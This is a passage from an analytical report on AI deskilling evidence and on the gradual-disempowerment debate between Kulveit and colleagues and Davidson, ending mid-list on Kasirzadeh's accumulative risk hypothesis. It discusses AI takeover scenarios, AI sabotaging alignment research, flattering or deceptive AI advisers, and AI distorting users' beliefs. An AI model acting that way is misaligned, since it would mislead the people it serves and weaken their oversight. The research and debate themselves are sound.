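*Deskilling*, in the strict sense, is the loss of a skill through disuse. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, describes it as the most straightforward kind of skill loss to treat, at least in principle, because the remedy is to resume practice. People usually relearn a skill faster than they first learned it, so a refresher might take days or weeks.

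New staff who have only worked with AI have no earlier skills to refresh. Axios' *AI threatens Big Law's talent pipeline* (2026) reports that AI is eliminating some of the entry-level work from which junior lawyers learn their profession. Teaching new staff to work without AI takes as long as full professional training, which is years for a lawyer or doctor, and requires teachers who can still do the work.

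Firms also cut the posts. They can rehire people within months if those people are still available, but after a few years many will have retired or changed occupation. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) cites figures that put AI as the leading stated reason for announced US job cuts for five months in a row up to July 2026. Stated reasons are weak evidence, since an employer may prefer to blame AI rather than poor sales. Total announced cuts were also 41 per cent lower than in 2025.

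It also matters who loses their job. According to a summary by the International Center for Law & Economics (2026), Erik Brynjolfsson and co-authors found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the fields most exposed to AI fell by roughly 16 per cent relative to trend after ChatGPT's release, while older workers were unaffected. That pattern would preserve today's supply of people who can do the work without AI, but leave fewer of them in twenty years. But some of the divergence began before generative AI, so AI may not be the main cause.

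Manual tools and records disappear too. A nurse who remembers how to keep a paper chart still can't use one safely if the only list of a patient's drugs is on the computers of the supplier whose system is down. Printed forms and a daily copy of the records are cheap to keep, and staff can start using them within minutes, but nobody can make the copy once the outage has begun.

Finally, checking can turn into approval by habit. *Automation complacency* is the tendency to stop looking closely at a system that is nearly always right. *The Capability Transfer* describes an experiment in which people withheld judgement 35 per cent of the time without AI, but only 1 per cent of the time when its advice appeared automatically. Rewarding accuracy made people withhold judgement more often, though still far less than without AI, so part of this habit may be quick to reverse. However, the researchers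 had chosen questions on which the advice was almost always wrong. When advice is usually right, accepting it is sensible each time, but the person gets less and less practice at judging alone.

Expertise also affects how carefully people check AI output. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, followed 20 professionals and found that experts more often reviewed the AI's work critically, while novices more often copied it or checked it only superficially. A firm that stops training experts may therefore lose the ability to notice the AI's errors and to keep working during an outage.

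A firm may not notice that its employees have lost skills until it turns the system off. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) describes an IT service company that stopped using software for fixed-asset accounting, which tracks the value of things such as buildings and equipment. The software had seemed to work well, but removing it revealed that employees had lost skills, which disrupted their daily work. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) reports that workers and managers may both fail to acknowledge such a loss while the automation is running. This case study of ordinary business software shows that the problem can occur, but not how common it is with AI.

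### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

The best-known field evidence on deskilling by AI comes from colonoscopy. A doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and an AI tool marks suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021 and then switched it on or off depending on the date. They compared 795 procedures from the three months before the tool arrived with 648 later ones in which it was off. Doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 28.4 per cent of the earlier procedures and 22.4 per cent of the later ones. All 19 doctors were experienced and had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

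Chance alone would rarely produce such a large fall, but the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. The centres also became much busier. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let them take more patients from their waiting lists, and total procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. Hurried doctors might find fewer growths with or without AI. The centres with the highest detection rates at the start also had the largest falls, as one would expect if those rates had been partly luck.

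Even with the AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of procedures, a lower share than without it a few months earlier. The difference could be chance, but it is a reason to suspect that the workload or the patients had also changed. Advanced adenomas matter most for cancer, and the average number found per procedure stayed the same.

Romańczyk told Rogelberg (2025) that the result was a surprise. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had come to rely on the AI and were less motivated and focused without it. If so, the problem is closer to complacency than to lost skill, and it might pass quickly once doctors know they have to work without it.

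A newer trial gives some support to this idea. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used AI. It counted the procedures in which the doctor found a polyp (a growth in the bowel lining) of at least 5 millimetres.

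| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group was significantly worse after losing the AI. The less experienced doctors had a higher final rate, but the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients and other factors. Mori, who worked on both studies, and the other Norwegian researchers point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas theirs had stopped. Any deskilling may therefore fade after doctors stop using AI.

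The Norwegian result is reassuring but not conclusive. For the experienced doctors, the data are compatible with a drop of about five percentage points. The AI hadn't improved their results, so they may never have depended on it. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase, and the group gained over a year of experience during the trial, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

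People are still using AI every day when an outage begins, so the Polish study is the better guide to the first days of an outage, and the Norwegian study is the better guide to a long one. Neither study covers doctors who trained entirely with AI.

### Learning to program with an assistant

Experiments on learning give more direct evidence of whether new staff acquire a skill at all. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, randomly assigned 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar code library with or without an AI assistant. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks and then took a quiz without AI. Those who had used the assistant did not complete the tasks significantly faster, and they scored about 50 per cent on the quiz, compared with 67 per cent for the others.

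The largest gap was in debugging, or finding out why code doesn't work, which is also the skill a programmer would need most if the AI failed. The group without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone. People in the AI group who handed over the coding or the debugging averaged below 40 per cent on the quiz, while those who asked for explanations or worked to understand the code averaged 65 per cent or more. But these subgroups had between two and seven members each. People also chose how to use the assistant, so those who scored higher may have learned more because they were more curious.

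The study took about an hour and the quiz came straight afterwards, so the result shows only that the AI group learned less in that hour. The study didn't test whether they would still be behind after a year on the job.

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave some people an AI assistant for a set of fraction problems, then removed it without warning. In their first experiment, the AI group solved 57 per cent of the final problems and the control group 74 per cent. But the researchers had excluded people who solved too few of the earlier problems, and the AI had helped weak participants avoid exclusion. When the researchers instead selected people by a test taken before any AI help, the AI group scored 71 per cent and the control group 77, which narrowed the gap from 17 points to 6. People who said they had mainly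 asked the AI for answers scored 65 per cent, while those who said they had asked for hints did about as well as the control group. The sessions lasted around 15 minutes and wrong answers carried no penalty, so the results may partly reflect how much effort people chose to make.

Results over longer periods and in other settings are mixed. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) reviews a field experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students, in which unrestricted access to an AI tutor raised practice grades by 48 per cent but lowered later exam performance by 17 per cent. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found no sign that using AI harmed performance immediately after it was removed, and less educated participants did slightly better. Most of this research covers minutes to weeks, whereas the pension office lost its fallback over ten years. Large datasets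 on AI use do not make up for the lack of long-term studies because, as *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out, they mostly record people using skills they already have.

### What people do during real outages

Outages are a natural test of how much people depend on AI. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled a registry of 5,868 outages at 30 AI providers and compared it with public records from Ethereum, a blockchain on which people run automated trading programs. On the day of an eight-hour outage, the number of operators releasing new trading programs fell to about two-thirds of normal. It was equally low two days later and rebounded on the third day. Programs that were already running kept trading.

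Many operators evidently waited for the AI to return instead of writing the code by hand. This shows that they depended on it, but not that they could no longer work without it. Waiting a few days may have been easier than doing the work the slow way, though a pension office has less freedom to wait.

Earlier evidence points to less dependence. *Beyond Code* (2025) describes research finding that Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023 had no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of Italian developers' output in the short period studied. Developers may depend more on AI now that the tools are much better, though blockchain traders are not typical of programmers. Customer-support agents who had used an AI assistant for several months kept working faster even when it was down, which Wu takes as a sign that they had learned from it.

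### Calculators, autopilots and pilots who still practise

Earlier worries about lost skills often had little basis. In 1986, Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart pooled 79 studies of calculators in schools and found that pupils who used them generally did at least as well on pencil-and-paper tests, except in the fourth grade. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) compares the evidence on AI with the record of earlier technologies. It concludes that people working with AI are often more capable, and that there is still little evidence that using it makes them less capable without it.

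Calculators are a weak precedent for outages, however. When one person's calculator breaks, everyone else's still works, so that person can borrow another. An AI outage can simultaneously affect every clerk in every office that uses the same provider.

Aviation is a closer comparison. Autopilots took over most of the flying, and fatal accidents per flight have fallen by more than 90% since 1970, though better engines, navigation and training also contributed. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* treats a 2014 simulator study by Stephen Casner and colleagues as the best template for AI. The study found that airline pilots had largely kept their manual flying skills but had lost more of their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose a failure and decide what to do next.

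The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 fits that finding. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The plane could still fly, but the crew did not recognise that it had stalled, and all 228 people on board died.

US airline pilots must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days, and they take regular tests in simulators. Since 2019, airlines have also had to train them to handle stalls and unreliable speed readings. The simulator sessions are probably the more useful model for AI, because the landing requirement mostly protects hand skills, which seem to last anyway. Enforcement is imperfect even in aviation, where the transportation department's inspector general found in 2016 that the FAA was poorly placed to know how often airline pilots flew by hand.

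Nobody has tested how much of aviation's safety comes from these rules, since no regulator would let some airlines skip the practice for comparison. But because the rules make every airline pay for practice, no airline can gain a cost advantage by skipping it. Without a similar rule, a hospital that pays staff to practise working without AI has higher costs than a competitor that doesn't.

In aviation, the fallback also doesn't have to perform as well as the automation. A pilot flying without an autopilot has to land safely but doesn't have to match the autopilot's fuel consumption. The pension office could similarly train its five remaining clerks to process 100 pensions a day and pay people with no savings first, provided it keeps an up-to-date list of those people outside the AI system.

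## Gradual disempowerment and its critics

The clerks at the pension office lost bargaining power as well as a skill. While the office could not run without them, they could ask for better pay or refuse an unfair order, and their managers had to listen. In *gradual disempowerment*, humanity as a whole would similarly lose its influence over the economy, culture and the state, slowly, as AI replaces human participation. No AI system has to rebel or malfunction for this to happen.

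In January 2025, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues set out the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* as an alternative to scenarios in which AI suddenly seizes control. By October 2026 it had reached a general audience through CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, which quotes a researcher calling it "a civilization-scale problem".

### The six claims

Kulveit and colleagues build their argument from six claims, which run roughly as follows.

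1. The economy, the state and culture broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. People keep these systems on their side in two ways: deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and simply because the systems depend on human labour and thought.
3. If AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
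4. Where a system already rewards things that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so a loss of influence in one makes losses in the others worse.
6. If the systems drift far enough together, people will no longer be able to command resources or affect what happens, and may not even be able to keep themselves alive. That would be an existential catastrophe.

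The central idea is that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. Because people have wages to spend, a supermarket stocks food they like. Even a government whose ministers care only about revenue has a reason to keep its citizens healthy and educated, because they then pay more tax. In the United States, individual income taxes and payroll taxes supply more than four-fifths of federal revenue. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

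The nearest real cases are *rentier states*, which are funded largely by oil or other natural resources rather than by taxes on their citizens' work. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI use, cites Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and attributes their citizens' poverty to governments that have no incentive to look after them. Many Venezuelans are very poor, but Saudi Arabia and Oman are high-income countries whose governments spend heavily on their citizens. Most people in those two countries do lack political power. Norway has remained a democracy despite its oil, but it was one before it found the oil, and it still taxes wages heavily. These cases support the claim that people lose influence when a state doesn't need their work, but they are weaker evidence that people also become poor.

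### How the three systems could stop needing people

A firm that replaces staff with cheaper AI can undercut a firm that doesn't, so even an employer who wants to keep people may be unable to afford it. Managers face similar pressure to let AI make decisions, because a company that waits for a person to approve each one will be slower. As wages shrink as a share of total income, workers control less of what the economy produces. Companies make whatever the remaining buyers want, and some of those buyers may be automated companies that need chips and electricity.

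A state needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and any of them can refuse to cooperate. Rulers have lost power because their soldiers refused to fire on a crowd. If a state is funded by taxes on AI profits and uses AI for administration and policing, such refusals would no longer do it much harm. It could still hold elections, but its leaders would have less to fear from ignoring the voters.

Culture has always needed people to make it and pass it on. A belief that left its followers unable to work or raise children tended to die out with them. AI weakens that limit because it can write and spread ideas by itself. An ideology that regarded human beings as obsolete could then flourish without harming the AI systems that produced it. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson criticises most of the argument for gradual disempowerment but accepts this point.

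Losses of human influence in one system make losses in the others harder to resist. Automated companies can spend their profits lobbying against limits on automation and persuading the public that such limits are foolish. People who have grown close to AI companions may vote for laws that give AI more freedom. A government with persuasive AI can discourage the protests that might have saved jobs.

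### Losing a share and losing the means to live

*Relative disempowerment* means that people's share of wealth and influence falls, even if they are better off than before. *Absolute disempowerment* means that people become less able to get what they need, which in the extreme case includes food and shelter.

Suppose the world economy grows tenfold while humanity's share of all income, from wages and property, falls from 100 per cent to 20. People then have twice their original income, so the disempowerment is only relative. If their share falls to 5 per cent, they have half their original income, and the disempowerment is absolute. Even a doubled income might buy less food if automated companies outbid people for land and energy and drive up prices.

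Relative disempowerment can still be an existential catastrophe if it is permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a humanity that remains numerous and prosperous but has lost meaningful influence over where civilisation goes. They call this permanent disempowerment only if people have lost that influence and have no realistic way of ever regaining it. Growing dependence on AI is not enough to establish either condition.

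### Earlier versions

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described a similar decline in *What failure looks like* (2019). Christiano worried that AI would make society much better at achieving whatever it can measure. A police force might use AI to reduce reported crime, which is easier than reducing actual crime. The measures would gradually stop tracking what people care about, while AI-driven persuasion would make it harder for people to notice. Christiano called this "going out with a whimper", and described a separate scenario in which AI systems seek influence for themselves.

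Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021) describes one scenario in which companies automate their management, trade more and more with each other, and eventually form a "production web" that nobody can understand or stop. The companies use up resources that people need to live, such as drinking water and oxygen. If one company holds back, another takes its place, so reforming a single company would not help.

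Kulveit and colleagues add an explanation of why institutions served people in the first place. They also extend the argument from companies to the state and culture, and describe how the three could fail together. Christiano's version depends on AI pursuing poor measures of what people want. In Kulveit and colleagues' 2025 version, that problem makes things worse, but people could lose influence even without it because they are no longer needed.

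### Could people live on what they own?

One objection to the claim that people lose influence when AI does their work is that people can own the AI. Davidson argues that if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems do earn wages, competition should push those wages down to the cost of the computing they run on, because anyone can make more copies of them, and this would leave them nothing to save. If their wages stay higher than that, governments can tax them at more than 50 per cent and give the money to people. Davidson grants that this would lead to great inequality, because only a small fraction of people own much capital, but some humans would stay in charge of the economy.

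Kulveit replied in the comments that it is hard to own a share of everything while the economy is changing radically, because today's companies may not be the ones that matter later. Kulveit's coauthor David Duvenaud made a similar point in an interview with Robert Wiblin. Before the Industrial Revolution, English aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections, yet they mostly missed out on the new wealth.

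Kulveit also replies that property rights depend on the state to enforce them. Davidson objected that this is already true. A co-author answered that a worker who loses their savings can still earn a living, but a pensioner who loses their pension might starve. When everyone lives on property or state payments, one bad law could do as much damage as a long series of bad laws does now.

Some people also disagreed about whether competition would leave AI systems with nothing. The same co-author pointed out that some companies earn more than their costs despite competition, invest the difference and gain a lasting advantage. And most Americans and Canadians could not legally invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time, so a brilliant AI financial adviser would not have got them a share of those companies' growth. A commenter replied that such rules restrict AI systems at least as much as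 people, so the rules would concentrate wealth among the humans allowed to invest.

These replies give good reasons to doubt that most people could live securely on what they own. They give weaker reasons to think that humanity as a whole would lose economic power. The aristocrats lost power to factory owners and merchants, who were also human. For every human to lose economic power, the wealth would have to end up with AI systems, or with companies that no person controls in practice. Kulveit argues that wealth could end up with such companies because people can collect income in name only. Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from offices that collected customs for medieval kings. The king once had a large say in what those offices collected and could spend the money, but now has neither power.

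### Who decides what people want?

Davidson expects people with money to keep control of culture even if AI produces nearly all of it, because producers have to make what their customers will pay for. Davidson also expects some people to fall for addictive or manipulative material, but thinks they will visibly do worse and lose status, and that others will copy those who are flourishing.

Kulveit thinks that this argument relies too much on economics, which usually takes people's preferences as given. Culture forms those preferences, so whoever produces most of it strongly influences what customers want. Kulveit's example is that people with very little money in India and Pakistan run anonymous social media accounts that influence American politics and even the opinions of billionaires. Davidson answered that humans would own the AI systems producing the culture. A co-author was not reassured,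 because people already produce clickbait for money, and shareholders in competing companies would have their AI do the same.

A commenter offered a more hopeful argument. The court of Louis XVI read Voltaire even though his ideas threatened it, because few writers who flattered the aristocracy were as witty. With AI, good writing would be plentiful. Even if only 1 per cent of the AI systems producing content worked for groups that wanted humans to stay in charge, their work might be nearly as engaging as the rest, and people could choose it if they found its message more appealing. People would then have good arguments on their own side, but they might still prefer content that flattered them.

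### Would leaders see it coming?

Kulveit and colleagues claim that AI will pursue society's bad incentives more effectively than people do. Davidson answers that AI could also warn people about those incentives. If researchers solve alignment, presidents and chief executives can have truthful assistants, more intelligent than any human, that tell them their current course leads to disaster. Because gradual disempowerment is slow, there would also be time to study it and respond with AI's help, whereas an AI takeover might be obvious only when it was too late. Davidson therefore suggests that most of the work on gradual disempowerment can wait.

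The replies mostly concern what leaders would do with the warning. One co-author asked why today's leaders so often appoint or listen to bad advisers. Another suggested that a well-informed leader might accept a hundred years of wealth and power in exchange for letting their AI take over afterward and do as it pleases. Rivals would feel pressure to accept similar bargains, because those who gave up power now might have none later. Even leaders who wanted to cooperate might find no division of the benefits that all of them accept as fair.

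Davidson thinks cooperation would be fairly easy because so few people would have to agree. Leaders would also deal with each other repeatedly, so if one broke an agreement, the others could punish them by refusing to cooperate next time. But this works only if leaders can detect cheating. Trying to make the best case for the other side, Davidson described how this could fail. One country's AI would need to inspect how another country built its AI before trusting its promises, and the other country would refuse for fear of revealing secrets. The threat of punishment is also much weaker if cheating once could give a country such a large lead that it would no longer need anyone's cooperation.

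While trying to defend the argument, Davidson also raised the possibility that truthful AI advisers would not exist. Customers might prefer AI that flatters them and their political side, and AI companies might avoid offering candid advice that made them look bad. The companies could then deceive themselves about what they were selling. Davidson found this more convincing than expected, but still did not think it a large danger, because AI has to be truthful wherever people can check it, which might make it truthful elsewhere too. The companies' employees would also have strong reasons to want honest answers.

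### Would people push back?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, disputes the claim that losses in one system spread to the others. Jedlička argues that Kulveit and colleagues consider only feedback that makes matters worse, while real societies also contain conflict and organised opposition. People react to what they expect AI to do as well as to what it has done, and their expectations can change the outcome. A bank can fail because its customers believe it will, and a widely believed forecast of disempowerment could provoke enough resistance to prevent it.

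A simple model shows how much depends on this. Suppose AI directly costs people 10 points of influence, on a scale of 100, in each of the three systems. Suppose also that each point lost in one system costs people c further points in each of the other two. The total loss L in each system is then

L = 10 + 2cL

which gives

L = 10 / (1 − 2c)

| Value of c | Total loss in each system |
|---|---|
| −0.2 | 7 points |
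| 0 | 10 points |
| 0.2 | 17 points |
| 0.4 | 50 points |
| 0.5 or more | All influence |

A negative c means that people who lose influence in one system fight harder to keep it in the others, as workers might vote for a party that promises to protect their jobs. Kulveit and colleagues' argument requires c to be positive and fairly large. They expect it to be, because decision-makers who resist replacing people will lose their positions to competitors who don't. Jedlička objects that nobody has shown that c is positive and fairly large. Nobody has published a measurement of c either, and it probably differs between countries and changes over time.

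Davidson also asked whether an economy, state and culture that reinforce one another might keep each other serving people reasonably well, if all three start out that way. A strong democracy, for example, could tax AI profits and share them out, which would preserve the public's economic power and so its political power. In the model, strong links magnify a shock in either direction, so the outcome depends on the size of the first shock and on whether people respond before it has spread.

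Opposition would not necessarily make the future safe. Jedlička expects sudden breaks and reversals rather than a smooth decline, and thinks the most serious disruption might come from conflict over AI before the most advanced systems exist.

### Would everyone lose power, or only most people?

Davidson's main doubt is that the process would disempower everyone. Perhaps dozens of people would control the few leading governments and AI companies. Those people might let citizens lose their influence, but Davidson finds it hard to see why they would compete so fiercely that they lost their own. After a couple of days of reading and thinking about the paper, Davidson's rough guess is that a scenario in which all humans lose power, despite technical success in aligning AI, is "10X less likely" than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

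Kulveit replied that nobody controls a large state or company the way Davidson assumes. The person at the top often serves the institution more than it serves them, and a president or chief executive who stops doing what it rewards can lose the job. People can also keep formal power after losing real power. British officials, for example, do many things in the king's name that he has no say in.

A commenter objected that kings did not lose their power peacefully. Charles I was executed after a civil war, James II was deposed, and Louis XVI was guillotined. British monarchs gave up most of their remaining power after seeing what happened to those who resisted. In a comparable future, AI would violently take over some countries and the rest would surrender, which is much closer to an ordinary AI takeover than to gradual disempowerment. The royal example shows that a title can outlast the power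 behind it, but it is poor evidence that the powerful would give up their power without a fight.

Davidson also questions whether handing decisions to AI would be bad. People can be selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. An aligned AI might govern better and carry out people's wishes more successfully than they could, much as a patient gains by letting a surgeon operate. The comparison is weaker for a permanent transfer of power, because people might change their minds about what they want and, unlike a patient who can still choose another surgeon, could not reverse the decision.

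### What "aligned" means

Much of the dispute is about what "aligned" means. In the comments, Kulveit distinguished a modest sense from an ambitious one. An AI aligned in the modest sense does what its developer wants and approves of, and resolves conflicts between those wants without doing anything egregiously bad. An AI aligned in the ambitious sense does what humanity would want after careful reflection. Kulveit agrees that ambitious alignment would prevent gradual disempowerment, but thinks the danger remains with only modest alignment. Davidson replied that modest alignment would remove most of the worry.

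Kulveit and Davidson disagree about whether AI that faithfully serves whoever operates it would be enough to keep people in control of their institutions. Suppose a finance ministry tells its AI to increase revenue within the law. The AI complies by drafting thousands of pages of rules that no official has time to read, and the minister signs them. Kulveit would say that this AI is aligned with the ministry, but that the people in the ministry have still lost control. Davidson would ask why the minister doesn't just change the instructions, given that he or she has a truthful AI to explain what is going on.

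Kulveit thinks the answer depends on whom the AI is aligned to. If a government's AI serves the state as a whole, officials end up approving whatever it produces. If it serves one person, such as the president, that person gains the powers of a dictator, which other officials and citizens would resist. Davidson suggests instead giving every citizen an AI that represents their political interests. That would address much of the problem, but someone would have to provide these AIs and make institutions listen to them.

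Some of the disagreement is only verbal. A co-author expects that safe AI will be more expensive or less capable than unsafe AI, so competition will stop people from using it even if researchers know how to build it. Davidson would call the result an alignment failure and the co-author calls it gradual disempowerment, but they could be describing the same events. Davidson similarly treats the flattering advisers as a kind of misalignment, but they might meet the specification their makers wrote, in which case no model in the chain has misbehaved in the sense used for indirect chains. Even if Davidson is right that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment need misaligned AI, an ordinary test against the specification might not detect the misalignment.

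Davidson also argues against versions of gradual disempowerment that require AI to stay slightly misaligned for a long time. During that time, millions of AIs would be working on alignment research. If they were aligned well enough, they would make each generation better aligned than the last until the problem disappeared. If they sabotaged the research, the danger would be an ordinary AI takeover. Davidson acknowledges that slight misalignment could persist if alignment gets harder as AI becomes more intelligent, or if companies devote too little computing power to it.

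### Labour's falling share of income

If AI is replacing human work, workers' share of income should fall, and in the United States it is already at a record low. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* covers businesses outside farming. Nordqvist (2026), in *U.S. businesses produced more per hour*, gave the figure as 52.9 per cent in August and noted that the series goes back to 1947. A broader measure, pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income, is lower still. It is on course to be less than half this year, for the only time since 1929, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). The two figures differ partly because the bureau adds an estimate of what self-employed people earn from their own labour.

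AI can't be the main cause of the long decline. The bureau's measure fell from roughly 63 per cent in 2000 to roughly 57 per cent in 2016, years before ChatGPT was released. Economists have blamed competition from imports, weaker trade unions, the growth of very large companies and earlier kinds of automation. AI may have contributed to the most recent part of the fall, but the national figure doesn't distinguish its effect from those of the other causes. A better test would compare industries that adopted AI early with similar industries that adopted it late.

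Even if AI were responsible, a lower labour share would not show whether Kulveit or Davidson is right. Both would expect the same figures at this stage, because the share that workers lose goes to the owners of capital, who are people. The labour share also measures only relative disempowerment. If total income rises by 10 per cent while labour's share falls from 53 to 50 per cent, workers as a group still earn about 4 per cent more.

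### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic and two research groups, provides evidence about individuals. Two of its four authors, Douglas and Duvenaud, also wrote the 2025 paper. The researchers used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week of December 2025. In the study, a person is *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. By this definition, losing a skill is not disempowering in itself.

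Since researchers can't see a person's true values in a chat, they mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment, such as when Claude confirms a delusion or writes every message in someone's romantic relationship. The most common severe type was the potential to distort a user's view of reality, found in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1,100 of the 1.5 million. At 100 million conversations a day, the same rate would produce about 76,000 such conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software.

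The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user who sent a message written by the AI and later regretted it. They found a distorted view of reality in 0.048 per cent of conversations and distorted actions in 0.018 per cent. These are probably underestimates, since people who regret following an AI's advice don't always go back and tell it.

Because these events are so rare, small classifier errors make a large difference. The classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, but the scale has only four levels. If it wrongly marked one harmless conversation in 4,000 as severe, a third of the conversations it marked as severe would be false alarms. The study also doesn't show how often people get equally bad advice from friends, horoscopes or websites, so we can't tell from it whether Claude made its users worse off than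 they would otherwise have been.

Sharma and colleagues also found that, in conversations users had rated, moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. They don't claim to know the cause, which could be a change in who submitted ratings or users' growing trust in AI. Users also gave conversations with this potential a thumbs-up more often than average. If companies train AI on such ratings, they may reward it for taking over decisions that people would later wish they had made themselves. This gives some support to Davidson's scenario of flattering advisers and to the claim that AI will pursue bad incentives effectively.

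However, the study measures something different from what Kulveit and colleagues predict. A person could have accurate beliefs and act on their own values but have no influence over the economy or the state. Sharma and colleagues suggest that teams of people and AI could link the study's findings to that loss of influence. If these teams outperform people working alone, but the teams' work reflects the AI's judgements more than the people's values, important work could drift away from human values before AI replaces anyone completely. The study does not test whether this is happening.

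### Attempts to define and measure it

Researchers don't yet have an agreed measure of gradual disempowerment, and the existing attempts measure quite different things. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that even for military AI, the concept still needs a formal framework that clearly defines it.

*Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) defines human economic power as people's share of all labour income, counting the work of artificial general intelligence (AGI) as labour:

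P = (human wage × human labour) / (human wage × human labour + AGI wage × AGI labour)

P is 1 when people do all the work and 0 when AGI does. The model assumes that human wages fall exponentially as AGI does more of the work, so it can't be evidence that they will. P also leaves out property. If AGI did all the work and everyone owned an equal share of the AGI, P would be 0 even though nobody was poor. The diagram in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) leaves out property too. It goes from people losing their jobs to people being unable to afford basic necessities, which is the step Davidson's objection about capital addresses.

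In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026), wages depend on two opposing effects of AI. As automation nears completion, fewer tasks need people, which reduces labour income. But AI can also raise labour income by making people more productive at the remaining tasks and the wider economy more productive. As a simplified example, if the share of tasks that need people falls from 10 per cent to 5, labour income holds steady only if work on the remaining tasks becomes about twice as valuable. The prospect of full automation therefore does not by itself determine how fast labour income would disappear, or whether people could save enough beforehand to live on.

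For a single person who takes advice from an AI, *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) defines an index:

disempowerment = what the person could have achieved alone − what they can now secure by their own choices

The index is the value of what a person could have achieved alone minus the value of what they can achieve after the advice, both judged by the goals they had before it began. If someone could have achieved a result worth 70 alone and can now achieve only 55, the index is 15. Helpful advice lowers the index. Judging by the original goals stops an AI from improving the score by persuading people to want less. But the model leaves out changes in people's goals, which are central to Kulveit and colleagues' fears about culture.

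*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) bears on whether it is enough for AI to serve its user faithfully. It simulates an AI helping one person in a small computer-generated world shared with a bystander. When the AI could intervene directly and tried to infer its user's goal and help achieve it, the bystander lost some ability to affect events in 96 per cent of the generated worlds. When it tried instead to keep its user's options open, the figure was 27 per cent. Making the AI more capable did not always make things worse for the bystander. So an AI can serve its user well and still weaken someone else, as Kulveit argues, but how often it does so depends heavily on the goal its builders give it. The simulation did not give the bystander an AI of their own, a vote or a court to appeal to.

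Sienicki and Sienicki use a number from 0 to 1 as shorthand for humanity's effective influence, but they offer no way to measure it and note that the number doesn't show how influence is distributed among people. Davidson and Kulveit disagree about that distribution, since a few dozen people might keep a great deal of influence while everyone else lost theirs. Testing their views against each other would require evidence about the people at the top. Researchers could record how often a minister or chief executive orders a change to an automated decision, what share of those changes take effect, and whether that share falls as the institution hands more of its work to AI.

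## Whether many smaller harms could add up to a catastrophe

Gradual disempowerment could end in catastrophe without any sudden disaster. Recent outages and market crashes were sudden, but most ended within days and none came close to destroying a society. Two philosophers have argued that smaller harms from AI could add up to an existential catastrophe. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) argues that these harms could weaken society until one more shock makes it collapse. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) argues that smaller harms could do far more damage together than separately. Both philosophers also have to explain why the damage would be permanent, and that step has the least evidence.

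### Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis

Most writing on existential risk from AI describes one decisive event, such as a superintelligent system seizing control. Kasirzadeh's *accumulative hypothesis* is that less severe disruptions could instead build up over a long time, "collectively eroding systemic resilience until some stressor event triggers unrecoverable collapse".

1. Many different AI systems cause disruptions, each far too small to be a catastrophe.
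2. The disruptions spread through the parts of society that those systems affect, such as finance or the news media.
3. Disruptions from different sources meet and make each other worse.
4. Society becomes less able to correct itself, so a new disruption is more likely to add to the instability than to fade.
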